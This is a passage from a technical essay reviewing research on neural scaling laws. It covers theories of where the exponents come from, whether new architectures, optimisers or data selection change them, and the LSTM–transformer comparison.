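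Their chess experiments raise a different difficulty. The detail a learner keeps can depend on the order of its experience, and a lower loss doesn't always mean it has learned more. They trained one model on games with the moves before the final position, as usual, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second model had the harder task and predicted its data less well, but it extracted more structure and was then better at judging which side stood to win.

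Epiplexity is a new measure with some limitations. Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate it from the training of neural networks. Their simpler method, which uses the area under the loss curve, typically gives figures several times larger than their more rigorous one, although the two correlate well. They stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure it measures will be useful for any particular task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) has since used the measure to guide the choice and generation of training data.

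So the first two steps hold in a weaker form. A system with limited computation must act on summaries that leave out some of its experience. It doesn't have to delete the omitted detail, and it can't assume that omitting it was harmless. What it omits also changes with the task, the number of examples and the computation available. Computation matters most for the third step, the claim that the trade-off between detail and performance depends only on the world. If the line between structure and noise shifts as a learner gains computation, the trade-off also depends on the learner.

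## Where does the exponent of a scaling law come from?

Step 3 is the claim that the world gives every intelligent system the same exponent. Compression alone cannot produce one. In the weather-station example, each extra bit per reading halved the typical error, whereas under a scaling law with an exponent of 1/3, doubling the number of parameters cuts the reducible loss by only 21%, however large the model already is.

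The returns are worse because a learner has many things to describe instead of one. Suppose a source has many independent parts, and part k has a variance of k^(−(1+a)), so later parts matter less. With a limited budget of bits, the best code describes the parts with the largest variances and ignores the rest. If it describes the first K parts, the remaining error is proportional to K^(−a). Doubling the budget roughly doubles K, so the error is a power law in the number of bits.

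But the exponent in this example came from the assumed list of variances. If each part had half the variance of the one before, the error would fall faster than any power law. A defender of step 3 therefore needs a further fact that produces the same power law for every learner. Researchers have proposed several candidates, and they disagree about whether the fact concerns the data or the learner.

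### The shape of the data

A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but if only the head's side-to-side angle and the lamp's brightness change, those two numbers determine every pixel. The possible photographs then form a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, in a space with a million dimensions. The number of independent directions on the surface is the intrinsic dimension of the data, d.

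Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a neural network maps its data onto a surface of this kind and uses its parameters to divide the surface into small cells. The exponent then follows in four steps:

1. If each cell has sides of length s, covering the surface takes about N = s^(−d) cells, so s = N^(−1/d).
2. If the network gives one constant answer throughout a cell, its error is proportional to s, because the true answer drifts by about that much across the cell. The squared error is proportional to s².
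3. If the network fits a sloping plane in each cell instead, it captures the drift and misses only the curvature. The error is then proportional to s², and the squared error to s⁴.
4. Substituting for s gives a loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

ReLU networks do fit sloping planes, so Sharma and Kaplan predict an exponent of about 4/d, with N now standing for the number of parameters. The prediction also applies to the loss that language models minimise, because a small error in a predicted probability raises that loss in proportion to the square of the error.

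On a two-dimensional surface, four times as many parameters halve the width of every cell and cut the loss to a sixteenth. In high dimensions, the same increase reduces the loss far less. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters in language models. Setting 4/d equal to 0.076 gives a dimension d of about 53. Halving the width of every cell in 53 dimensions takes 2^53 times as many parameters, or about 9 quadrillion times as many.

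Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory with a "teacher" network that computed an answer from between 2 and 19 inputs, and "student" networks of many sizes that learned to imitate it. They estimated the dimension d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer. The exponent fell as the number of inputs rose, and 4 divided by the exponent closely matched the measured dimension. When they used teachers that added separate functions of separate inputs, the exponent depended on the function with the highest dimension rather than on the total dimension, as the theory predicts for a student that can learn each function on its own.

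The theory does less well on language. In a small version of GPT-2, Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90, not the 53 implied by the 2020 fit. This doesn't contradict them, because they treat 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, which a network can exceed if the data have some unusually simple structure. But a lower bound doesn't explain the exponent's actual value, and their method of measuring d is unreliable above about 20 dimensions. The figure of 53 is also doubtful, because the 2020 fit didn't account for irreducible loss. DeepMind's Chinchilla study did account for it and found an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, which would imply a d of only about 12.

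Even where the theory works, the exponent depends partly on the learner. The 4 in 4/d comes from fitting a sloping plane in each cell and squaring the error. A learner that gave one constant answer per cell would have an exponent of 2/d on the same data. If the first learner needed 100 times as many parameters for some improvement, the second would need 10,000 times as many for the same improvement. Fitting curved pieces would give an exponent larger than 4/d if the true function were smooth enough. Sharma and Kaplan also expected an architecture that could find a lower-dimensional surface in the same data to gain more from scale.

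*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to the size of the dataset and finds that the exponent depends on the data only when the resource being increased, model size or data, is scarce compared with the other. The scarce resource then limits how finely the network can resolve the data. Adding more of a resource that is already plentiful, such as data for a very small model, only averages out random variation, and the exponent is 1 whatever the data. Bahri and colleagues consider the scarce case closer to how developers train networks in practice.

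Bahri and colleagues' image experiments test whether discarding irrelevant detail, as in step 2, affects the exponent in step 3. They took CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and merged the classes into broader ones. A network that only has to tell animals from vehicles could ignore a lot of detail that matters for telling a fox from a wolf. If the amount of relevant detail set the exponent, merging classes should have changed it, but they saw no visible change. Adding random noise to the pictures in a similar dataset had a strong effect on the exponent. The exponent seemed to depend on the input images rather than the task, although broad and narrow classes may depend on much the same features.

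### Skills in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the frequency of skills instead of geometry. In this model, a network's knowledge comes in separate chunks, or quanta. One might be closing a bracket and another the name of the capital of Peru. The network learns the most frequently used quanta first.

Suppose the k-th most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and every missing quantum adds the same loss each time it is needed. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, the remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others, which is proportional to n^(−a). This is the same sum as for the source with many parts. If each quantum takes the same number of parameters, the exponent for parameters is a.

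Adding data gives worse returns than adding parameters, because the network must see a quantum some minimum number of times to learn it. The amount of data needed to include the n-th quantum that often is proportional to n^(1+a), so the exponent for data is a/(1+a). If a, the exponent for parameters, is 1/3, the exponent for data is 1/4. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually predicts the exponent for model size well but underestimates the one for training steps. It adds that an alternative model, in which the two exponents are equal, seems closer to the published measurements.

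Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in a real language model by grouping its predictions according to gradient, the direction in which each example would push the parameters. They tentatively found that the frequencies of the groups roughly follow a power law that matches the measured exponent. This gives the quanta model some support, but nobody has an independent list of a language model's skills to check the groups against.

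The loss can also follow a power law even if no frequency in the data does. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) treats training as a search that repeatedly gets stuck behind barriers of different heights. If high barriers are exponentially rare and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the waiting times follow a power law.

### The statistics of text

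The geometric theory and the quantization model both rely on quantities that are hard to measure in language. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, February 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two statistics of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The word "peanut" makes "butter" much more likely in the next position, but has hardly any effect forty positions later. For tokens n positions apart, the correlation falls roughly as n^(−β). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as the context gets longer. With n tokens of context, the remaining gap shrinks as n^(−γ).

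The prediction follows from comparing the correlations with the noise in a finite sample:

1. In a training set of P tokens, any estimate of a correlation has a random error proportional to P^(−1/2).
2. A learner can detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than that error. Its useful context therefore reaches back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens.
3. The loss above the floor is this distance raised to the power −γ, which gives P^(−γ/(2β)).

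For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Cagnetta and colleagues measured a β of 0.88 and a γ of 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and cuts the reducible loss by 20%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, β was 0.94 and γ was 0.265, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. Halving the reducible loss would take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and about 136 times as much for WikiText.

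Cagnetta and colleagues then trained language models from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates. In a more demanding check, they compared separate learning curves for predictions from one preceding token, two tokens and so on. These curves look quite different, but after rescaling by the measured β and γ they fell almost onto a single curve.

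The theory has no free parameters, in the sense that nobody adjusts β or γ to fit the final curve. But measuring γ does use trained models. Nobody can count how often every long context occurs, so the researchers estimated the remaining uncertainty from the losses of well-trained models. Several architectures gave similar values, which is good evidence that γ is mainly a property of the text.

The small scale of the tests is a bigger limitation. Useful context in these experiments reached a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while the largest commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. In WikiText, the correlations fade in two stages with different slopes, and the prediction uses only the first, which covers about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the exponent should change once a model has enough data to use correlations over longer distances.

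Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to supplying what step 3 needs. They suggest that many deep architectures might have the same exponents on any given text and differ only in their constants. But their derivation assumes that a learner quickly makes good use of the context it can reach. They expect shallow networks and simple word-counting models to fail at this and have worse exponents. They also mention an artificial language on which convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, learn better than transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They leave open whether some undiscovered class of learners also has better exponents on natural text.

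### The case for universal exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue almost the reverse: the exponents of today's language models are fixed, but mainly by how the models work rather than by the details of the data. Their position paper, from June 2026, combines three earlier studies into one formula. If τ stands for training time, m for width, ℓ for depth and E for the irreducible loss, then

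total loss = c₁·τ^(−1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + E.

Width is the length of the vector, or list of numbers, that represents each token, and depth is the number of layers that process it. Training time is the number of training steps, weighted by the size of the adjustments they make. Liu and Gore hypothesize that data and design can change the three coefficients but not the exponents, and say this still needs more verification.

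The exponent of 1/3 for training time comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each token's score and divides by the total. With two candidate tokens, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 73% if it leads by 1 point, 99.3% if it leads by 5 and 99.995% if it leads by 10. The next token in a text is often nearly certain, so the right probabilities are sharply peaked and the model needs large scores to match them.

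*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this slows training. Let b be the overall scale of the scores in a model that already ranks the tokens correctly. Most of its remaining loss comes from cases where the top scores are nearly tied. As b grows, all the gaps widen and fewer cases are nearly tied, so the loss falls as 1/b. Training changes the parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss, which falls as 1/b². If b grows at a rate proportional to 1/b², then b³ grows in proportion to training time τ, so b grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). Halving this part of the loss therefore takes eight times as much training.

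The calculation assumes almost nothing about the data except that the target probabilities are peaked. Liu and colleagues found the same exponent in small networks trained on data with and without power laws, and in a network that classified handwritten digits. When they made the target probabilities much flatter, the loss fell roughly exponentially instead. They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models with published copies from many stages of training, and again found exponents close to 1/3.

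The solved part of the theory doesn't cover the later part of Pythia's training. The scores grew at first, as the calculation requires, but later stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues think the parameters were then rotating towards the right direction instead of getting larger. They saw the same behaviour in one of their small models, but they haven't derived the exponent for that case.

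*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) proposes that the width exponent of 1 comes from superposition, in which a language model represents far more features than its width m by giving them overlapping directions. Only m directions can be perpendicular to one another, so each feature interferes slightly with the others. The squared overlap between random directions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference and the loss it causes.

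The same study found that the exponent does depend on the data when superposition is weak. Such a network represents only the common features, so its loss is the total frequency of the features it leaves out, much as in the quantization model. Both explanations can therefore be right, for networks that store features differently. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a measured width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open language models. It cautions that the supporting measurements concern the layer that produces the scores and do not identify what governs the loss in the rest of the network.

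For depth, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, examined how each layer of a language model changes the vector for a token. In Pythia, most of the middle layers made small changes of similar size, and in deeper models each change was smaller. They concluded that many layers make roughly independent attempts at the same correction, which differs from the common picture of early layers handling grammar and later ones building increasingly abstract ideas. Averaging independent errors from ℓ layers divides the typical error by √ℓ, and the loss depends on the square of the error, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ.

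Their experiments with small networks show that depth does not always work this way. The student's depth exponent eventually rose to 3 when the teacher's layers all had the same weights, so that its calculation unfolded smoothly from layer to layer, but stayed near 1 for students with the same architecture when the teacher's layers had unrelated weights. With an exponent of 3, doubling the depth would cut that part of the loss to an eighth instead of a half. Liu and colleagues describe averaging as inefficient and suggest looking for architectures whose layers build on one another.

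Earlier work left open why the layers of a language model are so similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (October 2026) takes up that question and traces the depth exponent to the nonlinearity of attention, the operation by which each token gathers information from others. This explanation again places the cause in the model's design.

### From three exponents to one-sixth

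The exponent for compute follows from the other three. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given number of parameters, N, the loss is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion, each as N^(1/3). The loss falls in inverse proportion to each, so their combined effect on it scales as N^(−1/3).

Developers usually train on fresh text at every step, so the number of training tokens, D, is roughly proportional to training time and has the same exponent, 1/3. Compute, C, is about 6ND, and the best way to use it is to increase both model size, N, and D as the square root of C. The reducible loss then falls as C^(−1/6), the exponent in the worked example where each halving took 64 times as much compute. At the best allocation, insufficient training accounts for half of the reducible loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth.

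Liu and Gore compared these predictions with Pythia, with reconstructed results from the Chinchilla experiments, and with Farseer, an independently trained family of models. Most of their graphs hold the exponents at the predicted values and adjust only the coefficients. The more informative test lets the exponents vary too:

| Models | Resource | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
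| Pythia | Training time | 1/3 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 1/3 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Data | 1/3 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The agreement is good for a theory whose exponents were derived without using these curves, but it is not exact. Farseer's exponent for parameters is more than three standard errors below 1/3, though the standard errors are probably too small. For the data exponent, the Chinchilla study reported 0.28, a later replication found 0.37, and Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues got 0.30 ± 0.01 from much the same results that gave Liu and Gore 0.34 ± 0.01. The formula and the selection of experiments evidently affect the estimates more than random error does. Liu and Gore left out the least trained models (10 of the 245 Chinchilla results and 80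 of the 404 from Farseer) because the formula describes only large, well-trained models.

Small differences in the exponents noticeably change how much compute is needed to reduce the loss. With the values that the Chinchilla study reported, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, the exponent for compute would be about 0.154 instead of 0.167. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 91 times as much compute instead of 64. The fits support an exponent near 1/6, but they cannot establish that different models have exactly the same exponent.

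### What would change the exponent?

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict if developers change the data or the learner.

| Explanation | Effect of different data | Effect of a different learner |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry (Sharma and Kaplan) | The exponent changes with the intrinsic dimension | It improves if the learner finds a simpler surface or fits it with better pieces |
| Frequency of skills (Michaud and colleagues) | It changes with how often skills are needed | It stays the same if the learner still acquires skills in order of use |
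| Text statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | It changes with the correlations and the value of context | It stays the same for learners that quickly exploit the context within reach |
| Universality (Liu and Gore) | It stays the same while the right probabilities are peaked | It changes if the learner avoids softmax, superposition or averaging across layers |

The results for TinyStories and WikiText seem to support the theory that the exponent comes from the statistics of the text, since the two exponents differ and both are far below 1/3. Liu and Gore propose that the theories describe different stages of training. Early in training, a model's predictions are fairly flat, softmax has little effect and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent rises to 1/3 regardless of the data. On this view, the values of 0.14 to 0.19 come from early training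 and the Chinchilla results from late training.

This is plausible, but Cagnetta and colleagues gave their models enough parameters and compute that only the amount of text limited their performance, so the experiments were not simply short training runs. To confirm the reconciliation, someone would have to check how peaked those models' predictions were and whether the exponent rises towards 1/3 on the same text as the amount of data grows.

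The irreducible loss might also explain part of the gap. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the total loss at each context length, without subtracting the irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss is substantial over the range they measured, the apparent exponent will be too low, as it was in the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues.

The theories also disagree about reusing text. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the amount of text limits which correlations a model can detect, so training on the same text again cannot reveal fainter ones. Liu and Gore think that once the data are large and varied enough, the number of training steps is the constraint, so more passes over the same text could keep reducing the loss. An experiment that varied the amount of text and the number of steps separately could help decide between them.

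Step 3 requires an exponent that is set by the world and applies to every intelligent system, and none of these theories provides one. When the exponent comes from the data, it differs even between two collections of English text. The exponents that stay the same across datasets come from features of the learner, which developers can change.

The term "universality" can be misleading, because physical systems share exponents only within a universality class. A liquid at its critical point and certain magnets share exponents, although their molecules are very different. But a thin film of such a magnet has different exponents from a solid block, because the number of dimensions is one of the few properties that determine the class.

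Liu and Gore make their claim about current language models, which learn peaked probabilities through softmax by following the slope of the loss. Their theory gives no exponent for a brain or for an AI system that learns differently. They expect other universality classes to exist, cite preliminary evidence for them, and hope that studying this one will help researchers find better ones.

The softmax study suggests two changes that might improve the scaling. An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, might rotate them more efficiently than by following the slope of the loss. Or a model might choose the next token in stages, first a broad group and then a member of it, so that no single choice requires such sharply peaked probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues say this second change could fundamentally alter how the loss scales.

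## Has any change of method altered the exponent?

Step 4 is the claim that better design lowers the curve of loss against compute but never makes it steeper. Researchers can test this by training an old method and a new one at several scales and comparing how much compute or data each needs to reach the same loss. If the new method saves the same proportion at every scale, only the constant has changed, but if that proportion grows with scale, the exponents differ.

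### Evidence for a fixed exponent

The classic evidence for step 4 is *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from Baidu. The team trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on portions of each training set that roughly doubled in size. They searched for the best model for each portion, using about 50 years of processor time in all. In every field, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Better architectures and optimisers lowered the error but did not change the exponent within a field.

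This supports step 4 directly, though the evidence is limited. The team studied six models across four fields, so there are few comparisons within any one field. Their exponents describe gains from more data rather than more compute, and their translation model used an older kind of network than today's language models do.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, looked for changes in the exponents by fitting about 90 versions of a scaling law to results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the version they chose, newer methods make each parameter and each token count for more, but the exponents stay the same. This version predicted held-out results slightly better than versions in which exponents differed between architectures or changed over time.

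The chosen version explained about 91% of the variation in held-out results, and the alternatives typically explained between 88% and 91%, a margin too small to settle much. Most of the fits also left out the irreducible loss, because the data were too noisy to determine it. Ho and colleagues checked that the omission did not affect their estimates of the pace of progress, but it could lower the apparent exponents of the better models and so hide a real improvement.

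A more recent example is Muon, an optimiser that may replace Adam, the standard choice for nearly a decade. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that two studies found Muon improved compute efficiency by 40% across scales when the researchers adjusted its settings correctly for each model size. With an exponent of 1/6, a gain of that size lowers the reducible loss by about 5%, which is the kind of improvement that step 4 allows.

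### The transformer and the LSTM

The transformer seems to be an exception. Before its invention in 2017, many leading language models were LSTM ("long short-term memory") networks. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores what it retains from earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token in its context and can use any of them directly.

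Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, separately for each design. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

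A little algebra shows why a growing ratio implies different exponents. Let R be the reducible loss that both designs have to reach. If R = c·C^(−a), then the compute required is C = (c/R)^(1/a). Dividing the LSTM's requirement by the transformer's gives

compute ratio = K·R^(−(1/a₁ − 1/a₂)),

where a₁ is the LSTM's exponent, a₂ is the transformer's, and K combines the two coefficients and does not depend on R. If the exponents are equal, the power of R is zero and the ratio is K at every level of loss. If the ratio grows as R falls, then 1/a₁ must be larger than 1/a₂, so the transformer has the larger exponent.

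The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so 1/a₁ − 1/a₂ is about 4.2. Cutting the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5, a factor of 1.36, should therefore multiply the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute by 1.36^4.2, or about 3.6. The reported ratio grew from 7.9 to 29, a factor of 3.7. On these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer, so the ratio grows about eighteenfold with each halving.

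Most of the later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested left the exponent about the same. They built a "retro" transformer with an older activation function, older ways of rescaling the vectors and encoding word order, and an older learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version. Changing the optimiser from Adam to SGD, a simpler and older method, also had little effect on the exponent, although it made training less stable. Most individual changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the move from the LSTM, cut compute by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

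A defender of step 4 can therefore treat the transformer as a single exception and say that nothing important has changed the exponent since, but this makes the exponent a property of one architecture, and the next may have a different one. The exception also fits poorly with the argument from compression, because an LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size state, while the transformer, which scales better, keeps more of that detail available. This fits the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, in which learners that make poor use of context have worse exponents. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the transformer's better parameter exponent in OpenAI's 2020 scaling study to its use of long contexts.

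Some of the gap in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment may come from the set-up. They trained on passages of 128 tokens, but for the LSTM they passed errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have made it harder to learn longer connections. They also acknowledge that they found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and that a thorough search for better settings at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent. They did test a two-layer LSTM, but it scaled worse than the single-layer version they used.

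### A better exponent from better planning

Developers have also improved their returns to scale without changing the architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised them to spend most of any extra compute (C) on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data affects the scaling exponent, assuming Chinchilla's exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data are correct. Under that rule, the part of the loss due to limited model size falls as C^(−0.25), where C is compute, but the part due to limited data falls only as C^(−0.076). The data part dominates at very large scale, so the effective exponent for compute approaches 0.076, about half of the 0.154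 that a balanced split would achieve.

Gundlach and colleagues describe this as a gain that depends on scale rather than a simple change of exponent. A defender of step 4 could add that the better exponent was always available and developers had failed to use it. This is fair, but it shows that the exponent a development programme achieves can depend on what its developers know. The practical gain was modest, at an estimated factor of 3.7 for 2023 compute budgets.

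The transformer and the new balance between model size and data may account for most of the measured progress in algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their own results to 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain, to which the transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the new balance a factor of 3.7. The two make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. So efficiency measured against an LSTM can keep rising because developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything new. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise concludes that many past improvements saved more compute at larger scale.

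The largest transformer in the experiment had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or roughly 2 × 10^17 operations by the usual rule. The estimate for 2023 assumes 1.3 × 10^22, about 65,000 times as many. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their evidence for a difference in exponents is much stronger than their evidence for any particular gain at the scale of today's models.

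### Architectures after the transformer

Chen and colleagues claimed in September 2026 that further changes to the architecture also improve the exponent. They began with evidence that networks learn simple patterns early in training and more complex ones later. If so, a deep network wastes compute at the start. They therefore trained a shallower network first and added layers partway through, an approach called model growth. Another version added depth without adding parameters by passing each token through the same layers several times, with more passes later in training.

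They also tried a smaller change, which they call a boundary operator. In a standard transformer, each token's vector tends to grow as it passes through the layers, so each later layer changes it by a smaller proportion, and the deepest layers may do very little. The boundary operator rescales the vector between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group.

| Change to the transformer | Compute saving at 10^20 operations |
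|---|---|
| Growth by adding new layers | 1.55 times |
| Growth by repeating the same layers | 1.36 times |
| Boundary operator alone | 1.25 times |

Chen and colleagues tuned the training recipe separately for each design so that poor settings would not distort the comparison, and the savings grew with scale for all three. They then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times as much compute as the largest run in their fits. Its loss matched the predicted curve, with a saving of 1.8 times over a standard transformer, and they project a saving of 2.7 times at 10^25 operations.

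The improvement in the exponent is small, however. Between the large test and the projection, compute rises about 8,300-fold while the saving grows only by a factor of 1.5. If both designs have the same irreducible loss, this implies an exponent about 5% higher. With a standard exponent of 1/6, halving the reducible loss would then take about 53 times as much compute instead of 64. The new design saved only a factor of 1.8 in compute over a standard transformer that Chen and colleagues trained themselves. Their large model also matched a version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute, but OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and most of that larger saving comes from other improvements since then.

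Even so, a small change in the exponent contradicts step 4. A plausible cause of the change is the inefficient use of depth that Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found in language models.

The evidence on other designs is mixed. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token. Chen and colleagues cite a study that predicts a growing advantage for these models over ordinary transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold advantage. Chen and colleagues also found that repeating layers with shared weights did not by itself improve the exponent, and they cite another study in which models of equal computational depth did worse the more they relied on repetition.

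*Coupled Scaling* (2026) describes a clearer case outside language, in models that predict the forces on atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Researchers found that building suitable symmetries of this kind into the network changed its exponents for parameters, data and compute. A network without these symmetries built in has to learn them from examples. Building them in works because they are exact and known in advance, and language has few regularities like that.

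Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions, is harder to assess because it aims to improve performance on tasks, so loss on ordinary text is no longer the natural measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though each answer takes more compute. An exponent can't be calculated from a single multiplier, and Gundlach and colleagues leave open whether the benefits grow with scale.

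Synthetic data, which other models or programs generate, raises a similar problem. Chen and colleagues discuss HRM-Text, a 1-billion-parameter model that repeats its layers. It was trained on 40 billion synthetic and real tokens for about $1,500, and on reasoning benchmarks it was competitive with open models two to seven times its size. But its developers trained it on pairs of instructions and responses instead of ordinary text, so it is hard to separate the effects of the design, the data and the training objective.

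### Choosing the training examples

Selecting better data might also steepen the curve. A power law with a small exponent suggests that many training examples are redundant, because each one adds less than those before it. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that discarding the redundant examples could turn a power law into an exponential.

In a simple case, a learner has to find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1 from examples labelled "above" or "below". With n random examples, the gap between the closest examples on either side of the cut-off shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law. Most new examples fall outside the gap and add no information. If the learner could always choose an example from the middle of the gap, each one would halve it. Twenty such examples would locate the cut-off to within about one part in a million, while random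 sampling would need roughly a million examples.

But somebody has to find those twenty examples, and a random collection must contain about a million for some to lie that close to the cut-off. The error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, but only as a power of the number collected. Which of these matters depends on whether collecting examples or training on them takes more resources.

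Sorscher and colleagues worked out the theory for a perceptron, a simple network that separates two classes with a flat boundary in a space of many dimensions. A "teacher" perceptron labels random examples, and a "student" perceptron learns to imitate it. The hardest examples lie closest to the teacher's boundary and carry the most information about its position. If the student trains only on the hardest examples, and keeps a smaller share of the collection as it grows, its error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples it keeps.

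In the theory, this result requires two conditions. First, the share of examples kept has to keep shrinking. If the student always keeps the hardest 20%, the error falls quickly at first and then returns to the same power law as with random examples. Second, the ranking of examples has to be almost perfect. An approximate student called a probe ranks them. If the probe's boundary is tilted by 10 degrees from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of the collection brings no further benefit when data is plentiful. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. With any imperfect probe, the exponential eventually gives way to a power law. A perfect probe would need the same boundary as the teacher, which is what the student is trying to learn.

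The theory also predicts that the best choice of examples depends on how much data there is. With a small collection, a learner does better with the easiest examples, because hard ones mislead it before it has learned the broad pattern. Sorscher and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

In further experiments on images, the error fell faster than a power law over the tested range, as long as selection was stricter for larger collections. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, most ways of ranking examples worked poorly, and even the best allowed only about 20% of the images to be discarded without losing accuracy. ImageNet's creators had already removed many uninformative pictures, which may explain part of this. Selection was more effective for a network that had already trained on other images, which learned CIFAR-10 as well from a tenth of the examples as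 from all of them.

One of the best rankings on ImageNet favoured examples whose labels a network has to memorise because it cannot infer them from the rest of the data. These are mostly unusual pictures, while the easiest examples are near-duplicates. This agrees with Feldman and colleagues' work on rare examples.

Selection also uses compute. If a model one hundredth the size of the main one scores each candidate by reading it once, and reading takes about a third as much computation per parameter as training, then scoring 300 candidates takes as much computation as training the main model on one example. If the collection has to grow exponentially with the number of examples kept, scoring eventually uses most of the compute, and the exponential gain disappears when measured against total compute. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that developers could select a dataset once and use it to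 train many models, spreading the computation across them. That would greatly reduce the compute needed per model, but the saving would occur only once unless developers kept searching larger and larger collections.

Recent tests on language models indicate that better data has been very valuable, but they are less informative about the exponent. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared advances in models, from GPT-2 to the more recent open model OLMo-2, with advances in data, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. UltraFineWeb is far larger, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. Better data explained most of the progress in their comparison, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.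 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress might come from better data.

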